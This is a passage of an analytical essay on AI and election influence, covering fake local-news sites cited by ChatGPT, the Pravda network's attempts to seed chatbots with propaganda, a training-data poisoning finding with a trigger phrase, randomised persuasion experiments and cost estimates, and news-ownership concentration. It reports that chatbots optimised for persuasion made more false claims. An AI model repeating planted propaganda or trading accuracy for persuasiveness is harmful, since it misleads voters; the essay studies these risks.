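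A network of 37 websites showed during the 2026 midterms how little it can take to get cited in AI answers. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) reports that the sites all appeared on 15 September and mostly promoted Democrats. Ten posed as local newspapers, including the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate for Congress. When NPR asked ChatGPT 37 questions about ten congressional races, 19 of the answers cited at least one of the sites. ChatGPT also cited the network every time NPR asked about five city council candidates in Michigan. These counts are rough because NPR asked each question only once, and chatbots can answer the same question differently.

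Nobody has established who ran the sites. VisionHeight, the security firm that found them, suspects AI wrote much of the material because hundreds of articles appeared in batches. If so, the operator may have spent very little and, unlike an advertiser, paid nothing each time a voter saw the message. An individual could probably have done this as easily as a super PAC.

Voids may be growing because many news organisations block the programs that collect pages for AI companies. They do so because the programs take articles without sending back readers or money. The makers of CampSight, a tool for political campaigns, told NOTUS that popular chatbots often left out publications with paywalls and news companies that had sued AI firms. The 37 websites, by contrast, explicitly let AI companies' programs collect their pages.

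### The Pravda audits

The best-known attempt to supply chatbots with propaganda is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites. Its 370 sites published about six million articles in 2025, according to Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia "engana" chatbots de IA*. Few people read them. The Decoder reported that one site had fewer than 1,000 daily visitors. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article by the researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming", argues that the network's likely audience was machines rather than people.

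NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, drew attention to the Pravda network in March 2025 with an audit of ten chatbots, and ran a smaller test in January 2026. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues then tested four chatbots, working from Manchester and Bern, and reached a much milder conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). An article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) quotes their main figures. Volný's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* describes another test, by the German broadcaster NDR. Two later studies looked beyond the Pravda network. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports on a study by the think tank Demos, which examined claims from a Russian outlet under European sanctions. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) focused on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage.

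| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the network, ten chatbots | 33% of answers repeated them |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked claims, four chatbots | 5% repeated disinformation, 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites |
| NewsGuard, January 2026, in Pplware | Five false stories from the network | Half of the cases repeated them |
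| NDR, in Volný | 30 queries | Two cited the network |
| Demos, July 2026, in InternetUA | 3,000 answers from five models | About one in six supported the outlet's claims, 52% refuted them |
| GDI, October 2026 | 128 answers from each of two models on contested topics | 70% and 71% repeated contested or false claims |

The results range from 5 to 71 per cent, probably mostly because the tests used different kinds of questions. NewsGuard asked about stories it already knew the network had spread, and GDI looked for topics on which chatbots had the fewest other sources. These are reasonable ways to test for a weakness, but neither shows how often an ordinary user would come across propaganda, and no result in the table represents chatbots in general.

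Alyukov and colleagues conclude that references to Kremlin disinformation reflect gaps in information rather than manipulation. According to Riddle, a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue also concluded that such gaps let propaganda in. The study found more links to pro-Kremlin sources in answers about NATO or peace talks than in answers about Ukrainian refugees, but the language of the question made little difference. Other tests suggest that language can matter. In one described by Pplware, Microsoft's Copilot rejected a false story about a Danish student's death in Ukraine when asked in English or French, but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian.

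But a propagandist can create a data void and fill it at the same time, as GDI points out, so gaps and manipulation are not really alternatives. Anyone who invents a story is the only source on it for a while, because no newspaper has covered an event that never happened. If the data-void account is correct, though, six million articles cannot drown out good reporting where it exists. The other protection is that few people ask about an obscure falsehood unless they have seen it somewhere else.

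False claims could also enter AI answers through training data. This route is slower but more worrying, because a claim could stay in a model after its source had gone. Volný cites a finding that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model of any size, but the experiment taught models to produce gibberish when they met a trigger phrase. Getting a model to prefer a false account of a war that thousands of newspapers cover is probably harder.

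### What campaigns pay to influence the answers

How useful it is to influence AI answers depends on how many voters ask chatbots about politics. Reuters' *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters* quotes an estimate that 25 per cent of eligible American voters, or around 60 million people, have asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote. But NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study estimating that chatbots receive 650,000 political questions a week, or about 34 million a year. If most of those 60 million people asked within the past year, that would be only about half a question each. Either at least one of the estimates is far off, or they measure different things.

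Campaigns are paying for help to improve what chatbots say about their candidates. CampSight, from the progressive organisation Run for Something, asks chatbots questions as a voter might, then shows candidates the answers, the sources behind them and ways to improve them. It costs $9 to $250 a month for smaller races, and Run for Something (2026) promotes it as a way for poorly funded candidates to compete with better-funded ones. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation has published research on how models respond to questions about candidates and which sources they cite most often, according to The Standard (2026). The consultancy Visigent charges campaigns from $5,000 a month, or up to $50,000 if it also buys placements and approaches influencers. One of its proposals included a success fee of $200,000.

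So far there is little evidence that the expensive service achieves more. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a race for a transit board near Denver in which chatbots didn't recognise the office at all. One candidate's remedy was to get profiles for himself and his opponents on the election site Ballotpedia. Orderly pages on a candidate's own site also help. In the Georgia Senate race, chatbots repeatedly drew on Jon Ossoff's detailed and clearly labelled policy pages. But only about 15 to 20 per cent of citations on common voter questions go to pages a candidate controls, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Five Ways Campaigns Can Win AI Search*. States United found that the main source for questions about candidates was Wikipedia, where a campaign can't simply buy a better article.

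Steyer's $200 million didn't buy him prominence in chatbot answers either. Run for Something's case study found that chatbots ranked him sixth among candidates on affordability, the cost of living and education funding, and often cited Reddit threads alongside established newsrooms. The organisation thinks this contributed to his defeat, although he ranked higher with voters than in the chatbots' answers. It also sells a service to fix the problem, and the chatbots may have repeated what many Californians already thought of him.

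Visigent's plan would make money matter again, because it involves buying placements on sites that chatbots already cite, as well as posting on Reddit. Jordan Haines, who is in charge of technology at Run for Something, is less worried about such tactics than he was. In 2025 his team saw remarks on Reddit appear in AI answers the next day, but he told Reuters that models had since become better at telling reputable sources from the rest. NPR's test, published four days later, suggests that they still need to improve, at least in local races. If paid placements work, rich campaigns will have an advantage here too, but the evidence that they work comes mostly from a sales pitch.

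### What exposed operations achieved

AI companies sometimes report on influence operations they detect among their users, and most of the audiences described have been small. OpenAI's first such report, in May 2024, covered two Russian operations, one Chinese, one Iranian and one run by an Israeli company. OpenAI rated none above the second step on a six-step scale of impact. The second step means activity on several platforms without breaking through to real audiences. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that ran more than 100 political personas on X and Facebook. The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. Google reported in January 2025 that three quarters of the use of its Gemini model for influence operations came from operators in Iran.

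Even operators with state backing have found AI less useful than they hoped. A Microsoft report from August 2024, quoted by Jackson and Conroy for the Atlantic Council that year, found that nearly all operators were trying to use AI content but that many had gone back to simple edits and false labels. But operators haven't given up on AI. InternetUA reports that OpenAI has since blocked accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network that used ChatGPT to write material for influence campaigns.

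The sponsors in these cases were mainly states, or clients of firms that sell influence. Rich individuals hardly appear, perhaps because in a democracy they can do most of what they want openly and legally.

Exposed operations are also a skewed sample. An AI company's reports cover only its own models, so they leave out operators who run free models on private computers. Investigators also find careless operators, such as those behind DC Weekly, more easily than careful ones. An operation that slowly joined real communities might look like ordinary opinion. But the sample can also overrepresent successful operations, because one that reaches millions attracts more investigators than one that reaches nobody. The reports are good evidence that many attempts fail, but they don't show the overall success rate.

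### Identity checks and enforcement

Identity checks make fake accounts more expensive. Cambridge's researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. But verifying 10,000 fake accounts would still cost only about $49,000 in Japan, compared with $2,600 in the United States. The higher price would deter a hobbyist, but a state or a wealthy donor could easily afford it. The checks probably reduce the number of fake accounts, but they leave more of the remaining market to actors with money.

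Laws can displace the trade without ending it. After Russia banned third-party registration of accounts, vendors stopped selling verifications with Russian numbers in September 2025, but vendors in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. In April 2025 the United Kingdom became the first country in Europe to pass a law against the banks of SIM cards that supply the market, and the Cambridge team plans to use its index to measure the law's effects.

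Requiring stricter proof that users are human would have drawbacks. Millions of people online have no identity papers, thieves can take over verified accounts, and dissidents may need to stay anonymous. Schroeder and colleagues add that platforms have a reason not to search too hard for fake accounts, which inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue. Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower, told The Standard that people can keep changing a post slightly until some versions get past moderation. Practitioners interviewed by the Integrity Institute for the British regulator Ofcom described openings for fraud at every stage of paid advertising, from registering an account to delivering the advert.

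Chatbot makers seem able to do more. Google's Gemini cited none of the 37 sites when NPR asked it the same 37 questions, and Google's search summaries didn't mention them either. On seven questions, Gemini avoided the risk of giving voters a bad answer by declining to answer and pointing to outside sources. The contrast with ChatGPT suggests that a company's choices about which sources to trust can shut out a cheap operation almost completely, but those choices also give the company a good deal of influence over what voters read.

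These checks do little to limit a rich actor who spends openly. A billionaire can prove his identity, buy adverts in his own name and publish a well-organised website without using fake accounts that a detector could catch.

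## How much AI persuasion changes opinion, and what it costs

A campaign that can pay for reach still has to change the minds of the people who see its message. Researchers measure persuasion with randomised experiments. They ask a few thousand people how far they agree with a statement, then randomly assign each person to a treatment or control group. The treatment group talks to a chatbot that argues for the statement, while the control group talks about something else or watches a non-political film. Everyone then answers the question again. Because the groups are assigned at random, the difference between their average answers is the persuasion effect. Without a control group, researchers couldn't separate the chatbot's influence from that of the day's news. Some teams ask again weeks or months later to see how much of the effect remains.

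Researchers report the effect in points, which can mean two different things. Some teams ask people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 and report the change in the average. A ten-point change could mean that everyone moved by ten, or that one person in ten went from complete disagreement to complete agreement, so it doesn't show how many voters were persuaded. Other teams count supporters, so ten points means ten more supporters in every hundred people.

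Both measures describe only people who received the message, so the effect on a population is the measured effect multiplied by the share of the population that received it. If a conversation adds ten supporters per hundred participants and one voter in a hundred has such a conversation, support in the electorate rises by a tenth of a percentage point.

### What the experiments found

The earliest tests are now mainly of historical interest. Goldstein and colleagues' 2024 experiment used a model based on GPT-3, as did several others listed in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026). Many early studies also had people read a single message instead of talking with the model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive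 than reading 200 words by the same model.

The three experiments in that paper, published in *Science* in 2025, were much larger than the rest. In all, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but the average conversation lasted nine minutes. The average effect was 9.4 points on the 0 to 100 scale.

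A companion study in *Nature*, *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), tested persuasion about candidates instead of policies. It randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In the American experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants, about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Lin and colleagues describe their effects as larger than those video adverts typically achieve, but the advert figures come from separate experiments with different participants.

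Chen, Kalla and Le directly compared chatbots with campaign-style videos, in a study of 19,145 people and seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In August 2025 they asked Americans whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. A video of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with one of four models raised it by 20.3 points on average. On the minimum wage, a fault meant that participants saw a blank page instead of the video, so the team used a figure from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the participants. The resulting estimate for the video was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

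A second round in November used newer models, which always argued against the participant's own view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. The margins of error on these pooled figures overlap, although Claude had the largest effect and Grok the smallest on both issues. The team measured opinions only immediately after the conversation.

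In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with ordinary survey-takers, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research. Across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking to a machine, AI was 4.6 points more persuasive than the debaters, 5.9 more than the canvassers and 8.2 more than the ordinary survey-takers. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the human groups.

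Some of these effects extend to behaviour. In the last of the four studies, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while AI increased them by 21.3 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But it found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. Training a campaign chatbot to win arguments may therefore not make it better at winning votes.

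### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Larger models are slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training shifts opinion by about 1.6 points more, and a hundred times as much by about 3.2. Post-training, the further training that follows, can matter more. Two releases of OpenAI's GPT-4o, seven months apart and probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

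The team also trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the other person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open models but only about 0.6 to that of the leading commercial ones, perhaps because their drafts varied less, so choosing among them made less difference.

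Personal information about the participant, including age, party and stated reasons for holding a view, added less than half a point. This makes it less likely that private data will give a rich campaign a lasting lead in wording its arguments, though the data could still help it decide whom to approach.

Making many factual claims worked best in these experiments. Models that Hackenburg and colleagues told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more. They tested this in the contest with the debaters by slowing one version of the AI to the debaters' pace and limiting its messages to about the same length as theirs, roughly 55 words instead of 294. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 a conversation to 12, and it lost its lead over debaters who had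 practised for eight hours with an AI coach. Participants also enjoyed the slower version less and felt less understood by it, so the drop in claims may not fully explain the result.

In the seven-model comparison, Chen and colleagues reused the same instruction to rely on facts. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. When they had another model rate the transcripts, the use of sources and numbers was barely associated with opinion change, while calls to action, such as a suggestion to sign a petition, were strongly associated with it. People who are already changing their minds may invite more calls to action, so this association doesn't show what caused the change.

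### The loss of accuracy

In the *Science* experiments, an automated check validated against professional fact-checkers rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When told to rely on facts, the more persuasive release of GPT-4o was accurate in 62 per cent of its claims, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points. With that combination, the model made about 22 claims per conversation and got 30 per cent of them wrong, compared with 16 per cent in the average condition.

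Lying doesn't seem to help a model persuade people. When the team told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who co-wrote both the *Nature* and the *Science* papers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A model pushed to produce many claims probably runs short of good ones and adds bad ones.

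Participants in the contest with the experts were poor at noticing false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had made things up, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. A campaign that pays for persuasion therefore has little reason to pay for accuracy, unless journalists or opponents can read its chatbot's private conversations. The political scientists Vargiu and Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), warn that even models instructed to be truthful can spread inaccuracies unevenly between the two sides.

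### What small models do to the advantage of wealth

Hackenburg and colleagues applied their reward model to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop. The model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. This supports the view that free models narrow the gap in quality between rich and poor campaigns.

However, the small model relied on a large one to help choose its words, because the reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the team trained through OpenAI's paid service. The training also required data from 56,283 conversations with paid participants, which would cost about $135,000 at $2.39 each, a price explained later in this section. A state or a super PAC could easily afford that and a local charity could not, though only one group has to collect and release the data for others to benefit.

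Campaigns can usually rent the best model, so the gap between it and other models matters less than it may seem. The computing for one persuasive conversation cost about five cents in 2025. At that price, rich and poor candidates can both use the most persuasive system on the market, as long as the company behind it allows political persuasion. An unequal advantage could still come from private post-training methods, which Hackenburg and colleagues warned about. AI companies are the most likely to have such methods, and rich individuals would have to hire people to develop them.

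### The price of one persuaded voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla et al., 2025) calculates the cost of persuading someone when a campaign also has to pay for their attention. It starts with two survey experiments on 10,417 people. In the first, participants watched an unrelated film, watched a three-minute video of a teacher who supported lower tuition fees for undocumented immigrants, or discussed the policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The chatbot told some people that it was an AI and others that it was human, which made no difference. The video and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 points, and about 5 of those points remained five weeks later.

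The second experiment covered immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, using a newer Claude model and real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot again did no better than the adverts, and slightly worse when the team measured opinion on a five-point scale.

The cost per persuaded voter is then

C = *p* / (*Ek*)

where *p* is the price of one viewing or one conversation, *E* is the lasting effect in the experiment (5 points, or 0.05) and *k* is the share of that effect that survives in real life.

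For adverts, Chen and colleagues used a price of $50 per thousand viewings, based on what practitioners told them about YouTube in the 2024 election. They also asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the experimental effect would remain with a real advert. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 14 per cent. The team used the lowest figure, 1 per cent, which implies that an advert persuades one viewer in 2,000, at a cost of $100 per persuaded voter.

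The team recruited people to talk to chatbots in three ways. An advert on Meta's platforms inviting users to chat cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. Another, which offered users $1, produced 102 conversations for about $264. On Prolific, a site where people answer surveys for money, each conversation cost $2.39. Including computing, and assuming the whole 5-point effect holds, each persuaded voter cost $74 with the first advert, $53 with the second and $48 on Prolific.

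The 2026 journal version reaches the same conclusion. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports that version's range as $48 to $75, compared with $100. He also gives 5,150 participants for the first experiment. The preprint gives 5,198 in the text, but the lower number fits the total of 10,417.

Chatbots look cheaper only because Chen and colleagues assume, as they openly state, that *k* is 1 per cent for adverts and 100 per cent for chatbots. The table shows the results when *k* is the same for both.

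| Share of the effect that survives (*k*) | Adverts | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,800–7,400 |
| 14% | $7 | $340–530 |
| 100% | $1 | $48–74 |

If adverts and chatbots keep the same share of their effect, adverts are 48 to 74 times cheaper, because a viewing costs five cents and a conversation costs a few dollars. Chatbots may reasonably keep a larger share, since a person who has agreed to chat is attentive, while a person waiting for a YouTube video to start may not be. But if adverts keep 1 per cent of their effect, chatbots have to keep at least half of theirs to compete. If adverts keep the 14 per cent that the median expert expected, chatbots can't compete even if they keep all of theirs.

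Some of the other choices favour adverts and some count against them. The lasting effect for adverts comes from the three-minute video, so it is probably too large for a 30-second one. But the price of $50 per thousand is far above the $2.70 to $8.10 in Google's own data. Chen and colleagues also counted a conversation as soon as the user had typed one message. Of the 102 people who came for the dollar, only 73 typed a second message, and counting only those people raises the cost from $53 to about $73.

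Newer models should lower the chatbot costs. If the lead of 20.3 points to 13.5 in the 2026 comparison lasted for five weeks, which nobody has measured, the range would fall from $48 to $74 down to about $32 to $49. That reduction is still far too small to offset a 48-fold difference in the price of an exposure.

### What $10 million would buy

At the costs per persuaded voter that Chen and colleagues give, $10 million would persuade 100,000 voters through adverts or between about 135,000 and 208,000 through chatbots. This assumes that each additional voter costs the same to persuade.

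At 5 percentage points per conversation, it takes 20 conversations to persuade one person, so the chatbot campaign needs between 2.7 and 4.2 million conversations. Chen and colleagues doubt that it could get that many. Prolific has about 110,000 users in the United States, and talking to all of them would persuade 5,500 voters. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert offering $1, fewer than 1% typed two messages. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. Using both sources would take roughly $4.5 million of the budget, and to spend the rest, the campaign would have to get people who had already ignored its invitation to take part.

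Chen and colleagues stress that ordinary adverts scale more easily, but adverts have limits too. The $10 million would buy 200 million viewings. YouTube estimates that a month-long campaign reaches 42 million people, which would persuade 21,000 voters by the team's figures. If the campaign spent the whole sum there in one month, each person would see the advert nearly five times, probably with less effect each time. But a campaign can also advertise on television and other sites, and people don't have to agree to a conversation to see an advert.

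Suppose, as an invented example, that persuading the first voter with a chatbot costs $48 and the price rises by $1 for every further thousand voters. Then $10 million would pay to persuade about 101,000 voters, compared with 208,000 at a constant $48. If the price started at $74, the total would be about 86,000 instead of 135,000. In both cases, chatbots would lose their apparent advantage over adverts that cost a constant $100 per persuaded voter, and a second $10 million would add only about 55,000 voters.

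As in the advert auctions, the rising price reduces the richer side's lead. Under the same assumptions, an opponent with $1 million would persuade between 12,000 and 18,000 voters, so a side with ten times the money would persuade only six or seven times as many.

If two opponents each spend $10 million on equally effective chatbots, they win over equal numbers of voters and the net change is zero. If one side sticks to adverts at $100 per voter won over, the side using chatbots comes out ahead by 35,000 to 108,000 voters, assuming the cost per voter stays constant. That lead would be useful in a close race, but it lasts only until the other side switches to chatbots too.

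The richest donors would be the first to run out of people willing to talk to a chatbot. At constant prices, the $445 million to $500 million that Musk gave in the 2026 midterms would persuade 6 to 10 million people by chatbot. That would take at least 120 million conversations, about a hundred times as many as the Meta advert could be expected to produce. For now, a well-funded campaign for a single Senate seat could use up most of the people willing to have such conversations, and a billionaire could add little except by paying them more.

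### From paid participants to the electorate

Nearly all of these results come from people who take surveys for money and had agreed in advance to pay attention. In the contest with the experts, they typically talked for 14 minutes. Chen and colleagues found in their transcripts that people recruited through Prolific engaged more willingly with the chatbot than those recruited through Meta. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than humans in 45 of the 49 groups of participants they examined, including different ages and political views, though everyone in these groups had volunteered.

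The effects fade. According to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, about a third of the shift remained after more than a month. The other follow-ups are consistent with this.

| Experiment | Time after the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | More than a month | About a third |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | One month | 36–42% |
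| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Five weeks | About 38% of new supporters |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Five to ten months | 14% |

In the last of these, the effect of AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The extra donations to Save the Children had also disappeared when the team offered people a new bonus four and a half months later. It is still remarkable that one short chat has any effect after ten months. But if only 14 per cent of the original 13 points in Chen and colleagues' first experiment survived until polling day, a campaign's cost per persuaded voter would rise from $48–74 to about $130–200. Campaigns would do better to hold their conversations in the last few weeks, although their rivals want the same voters' attention then.

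Repeated conversations might sustain the effect or add to it. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as an open question. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust them, but add that such long-term contact would also cost more.

These experiments also exposed each participant to only one persuader, arguing one side. In a real campaign, a voter who has talked to one candidate's chatbot will also see the other candidate's adverts, argue with relatives and perhaps ask a second chatbot whether the first was right. This may partly explain why campaigns achieve so little when researchers measure their effects in the field. Chen and colleagues justify their 1 per cent by citing Kalla and Broockman's analysis of 49 field experiments, which found that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in general elections. Hackenburg and colleagues cite 59 experiments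 on political adverts by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, who found small effects whatever the context, message, sender or receiver.

AI conversation could be an exception, since the field studies mostly predate it and it is clearly more persuasive than adverts in the laboratory. A person's opinion on tuition fees is easier to change than their vote for president. Lin and colleagues found an effect of 3.9 points among likely Trump voters, which is much smaller than most of the effects on policy opinions, although the scales differ. However, Argyle (2025) reports two experiments in which AI-written arguments on policy also shifted support towards candidates who shared the view being argued for.

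A randomized trial would settle the matter. A campaign would offer its chatbot to some voters at random, then compare the opinions of everyone offered it, including those who ignored the offer, with the opinions of everyone else in the trial. Based on the Meta figures, fewer than 1% would accept, so even a 5-point effect on those who chatted would average less than 0.05 points across everyone offered the chatbot. Detecting an effect that small would take millions of voters. The effect could therefore be too small to measure and still amount to several thousand votes in a large state.

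Hackenburg and colleagues note that online messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how well they persuade. A campaign with an average chatbot and a large audience should therefore usually persuade more people than one with a highly persuasive chatbot and a small audience. A company whose chatbot people already use has that large audience and wouldn't have to pay $2.39 to start a conversation. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025.

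## How concentrated online news and AI citations are

The owner of a popular news outlet, like the maker of a popular chatbot, already has an audience and doesn't have to pay for each reader. This advantage is greater when more of a country's news comes from a few owners. AI systems could increase it further if they cite a narrower set of sources than people read.

### Shares of visits and shares of attention

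Take an invented country with five news sites, each with a different owner, whose shares of all news visits are 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared shares:

30² + 25² + 20² + 15² + 10² = 2,250

The HHI runs from near 0, when many small owners split the market, to 10,000, when one owner has all of it. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of owners, which is how many owners of equal size would produce the same score. Here it is 4.4, slightly less than five because the sites' shares are unequal. The top-four share, a simpler measure, is 90 per cent.

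If the owner of the largest site buys the third largest, the shares become 50, 25, 15 and 10 per cent, the HHI rises by 1,200 to 3,450, and the effective number of owners falls to 2.9. Any merger raises the HHI by twice the product of the two merging shares, which here is 2 × 30 × 20.

The top-four share can miss large differences in concentration. *Who Owns the Online Media?* (Matter and Widmer, 2026) compares four firms that have 15 per cent each with one firm that has 45 per cent and three that have 5 per cent each. Both groups have a top-four share of 60 per cent, but the first adds 900 to the HHI and the second adds 2,100. Under the 2010 guidelines of American competition authorities, an HHI below 1,500 counts as low, 1,500 to 2,500 as moderate and above 2,500 as high.

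A count of visits doesn't show how much each reader relies on an outlet. Matter and Widmer give the example of an outlet with ten readers, who each divide their attention equally between it and nine other outlets. It gets a tenth of each reader's attention, which adds up to one person's full attention. A second outlet has only two readers, but they follow no other news, so it gets the full attention of two people.

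The economist Andrea Prat turned this idea into a measure called attention share, which is the share of a voter's news time spent on one outlet, averaged over all voters. To see how well visits can stand in for attention, Matter and Widmer calculated attention shares from the news accounts that 6,475 American Twitter users followed. The correlation with shares of visits was 69 per cent, so the two measures usually agree but can differ a good deal for a single outlet.

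### The most an owner could do to an election

Kennedy and Prat, in *Where do people get their news?*, use attention share to put an upper limit on an owner's power over votes. Suppose two candidates, A and B, are running, and B would get a share *s* of the votes if all news were unbiased. An owner with attention share *a* then puts all its outlets behind A. In the worst case, that wins over a share *a* of the whole electorate, and no other outlet changes its coverage in response. B is left with (1 − *a*)*s*. The owner can just force a tie if

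(1 − *a*)*s* = 1/2, which means *s* = 1/(2(1 − *a*))

With unbiased news, B would have led by *s* − (1 − *s*), or 2*s* − 1. Putting in the value of *s* gives the largest lead the owner could wipe out:

power = *a*/(1 − *a*)

An owner with a third of all attention has a power of 1/2, so it could turn a 75–25 defeat into a tie. This is an upper limit because it assumes that voters never notice the bias, discount it or switch outlets. If only a fraction ν of voters behave this way, ν*a* replaces *a* in the formula.

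Kennedy and Prat estimated attention shares from a 2017 online survey of more than 72,000 people in 36 countries. The survey asked which sources people had used in the past week but not for how long, so they split each person's attention equally among their sources. For nine of the countries, the table gives the leading organisation and an HHI calculated from attention shares instead of market shares.

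| Country | Leading organisation | Attention share | Largest lead it could wipe out | Attention HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Naver | 26.1% | 35 points | 1,526 |
| United Kingdom | BBC | 25.1% | 34 points | 1,268 |
| Singapore | MediaCorp | 22.4% | 29 points | 1,375 |
| Switzerland | Tamedia | 21.3% | 27 points | 1,074 |
| Italy | RAI | 13.6% | 16 points | 589 |
| Germany | ARD | 11.6% | 13 points | 474 |
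| United States | News Corp | 10.4% | 12 points | 317 |
| France | TF1 | 8.6% | 9 points | 313 |
| Turkey | Dogan Media | 7.5% | 8 points | 306 |

These HHIs are nearly all low by the standards of competition law. But Kennedy and Prat argue that the index doesn't measure the political risk, since even in the United States one company could in theory reverse a 12-point lead.

The theoretical figure is far above anything researchers have observed. Kennedy and Prat cite a review that put persuasion rates at 6 to 20 per cent. If those rates are used as a rough substitute for ν, News Corp could wipe out a lead of about 0.6 to 2.1 points, which would decide only a close election. Influence also depends on the audience, because an owner gains little by persuading people who already agree. When only self-described centrists were counted, News Corp's maximum fell from 12 points to 8, while that of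 Rupert Murdoch's British outlets rose from 8 to 11.

The BBC, RAI and ARD are public broadcasters, and a public broadcaster was among the top three organisations in 27 of the 36 countries. A large part of the most concentrated attention therefore goes to organisations that billionaires cannot buy, although governments may be able to pressure them. Public broadcasters also reduce the share held by private owners. If private outlets absorbed the public broadcasters' audience in proportion to their own size, the German index would rise from 474 to 1,087 and the Swiss index from 1,074 to 2,434. The British index would fall to 813 because no private owner there is close to the BBC in size.

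An owner can also help a politician by leaving a story out. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, Prat describes a model in which a government that wants to suppress bad news has to compensate every outlet for the scoop it gives up, so suppression costs more when there are more independent owners. In Peru, the security chief of President Alberto Fujimori kept records of his payments to most of the country's television networks and newspapers. Prat adds that national leaders stay in office about five years where the top five newspapers have less than 75 per cent of the audience, and more than ten where they have more. But long tenure could instead be the cause of concentration, since a leader who stays in office for a decade has time to put the press under allies' control.

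### Which news outlets AI systems cite

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, with Kathleen Carley, 2026) compares the ownership of online news with the sources that AI systems cite. It matches 9,761 news sites to owners listed on Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata. It then uses traffic estimates from the analytics firm SimilarWeb to calculate an HHI for 77 countries, 42 of which had fairly good data. The median HHI in those 42 was 1,715, equivalent to about 5.8 owners of equal size. In the median country, the largest owner had 29 per cent of the traffic and the largest four had 72 per cent.

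Online news traffic can be more concentrated in a country with more owners. The United Kingdom has 215 identified owners and Turkey has 26, but the British HHI is higher, at 1,877 against 1,360, because the BBC gets 40 per cent of the British traffic that the study could assign to an owner.

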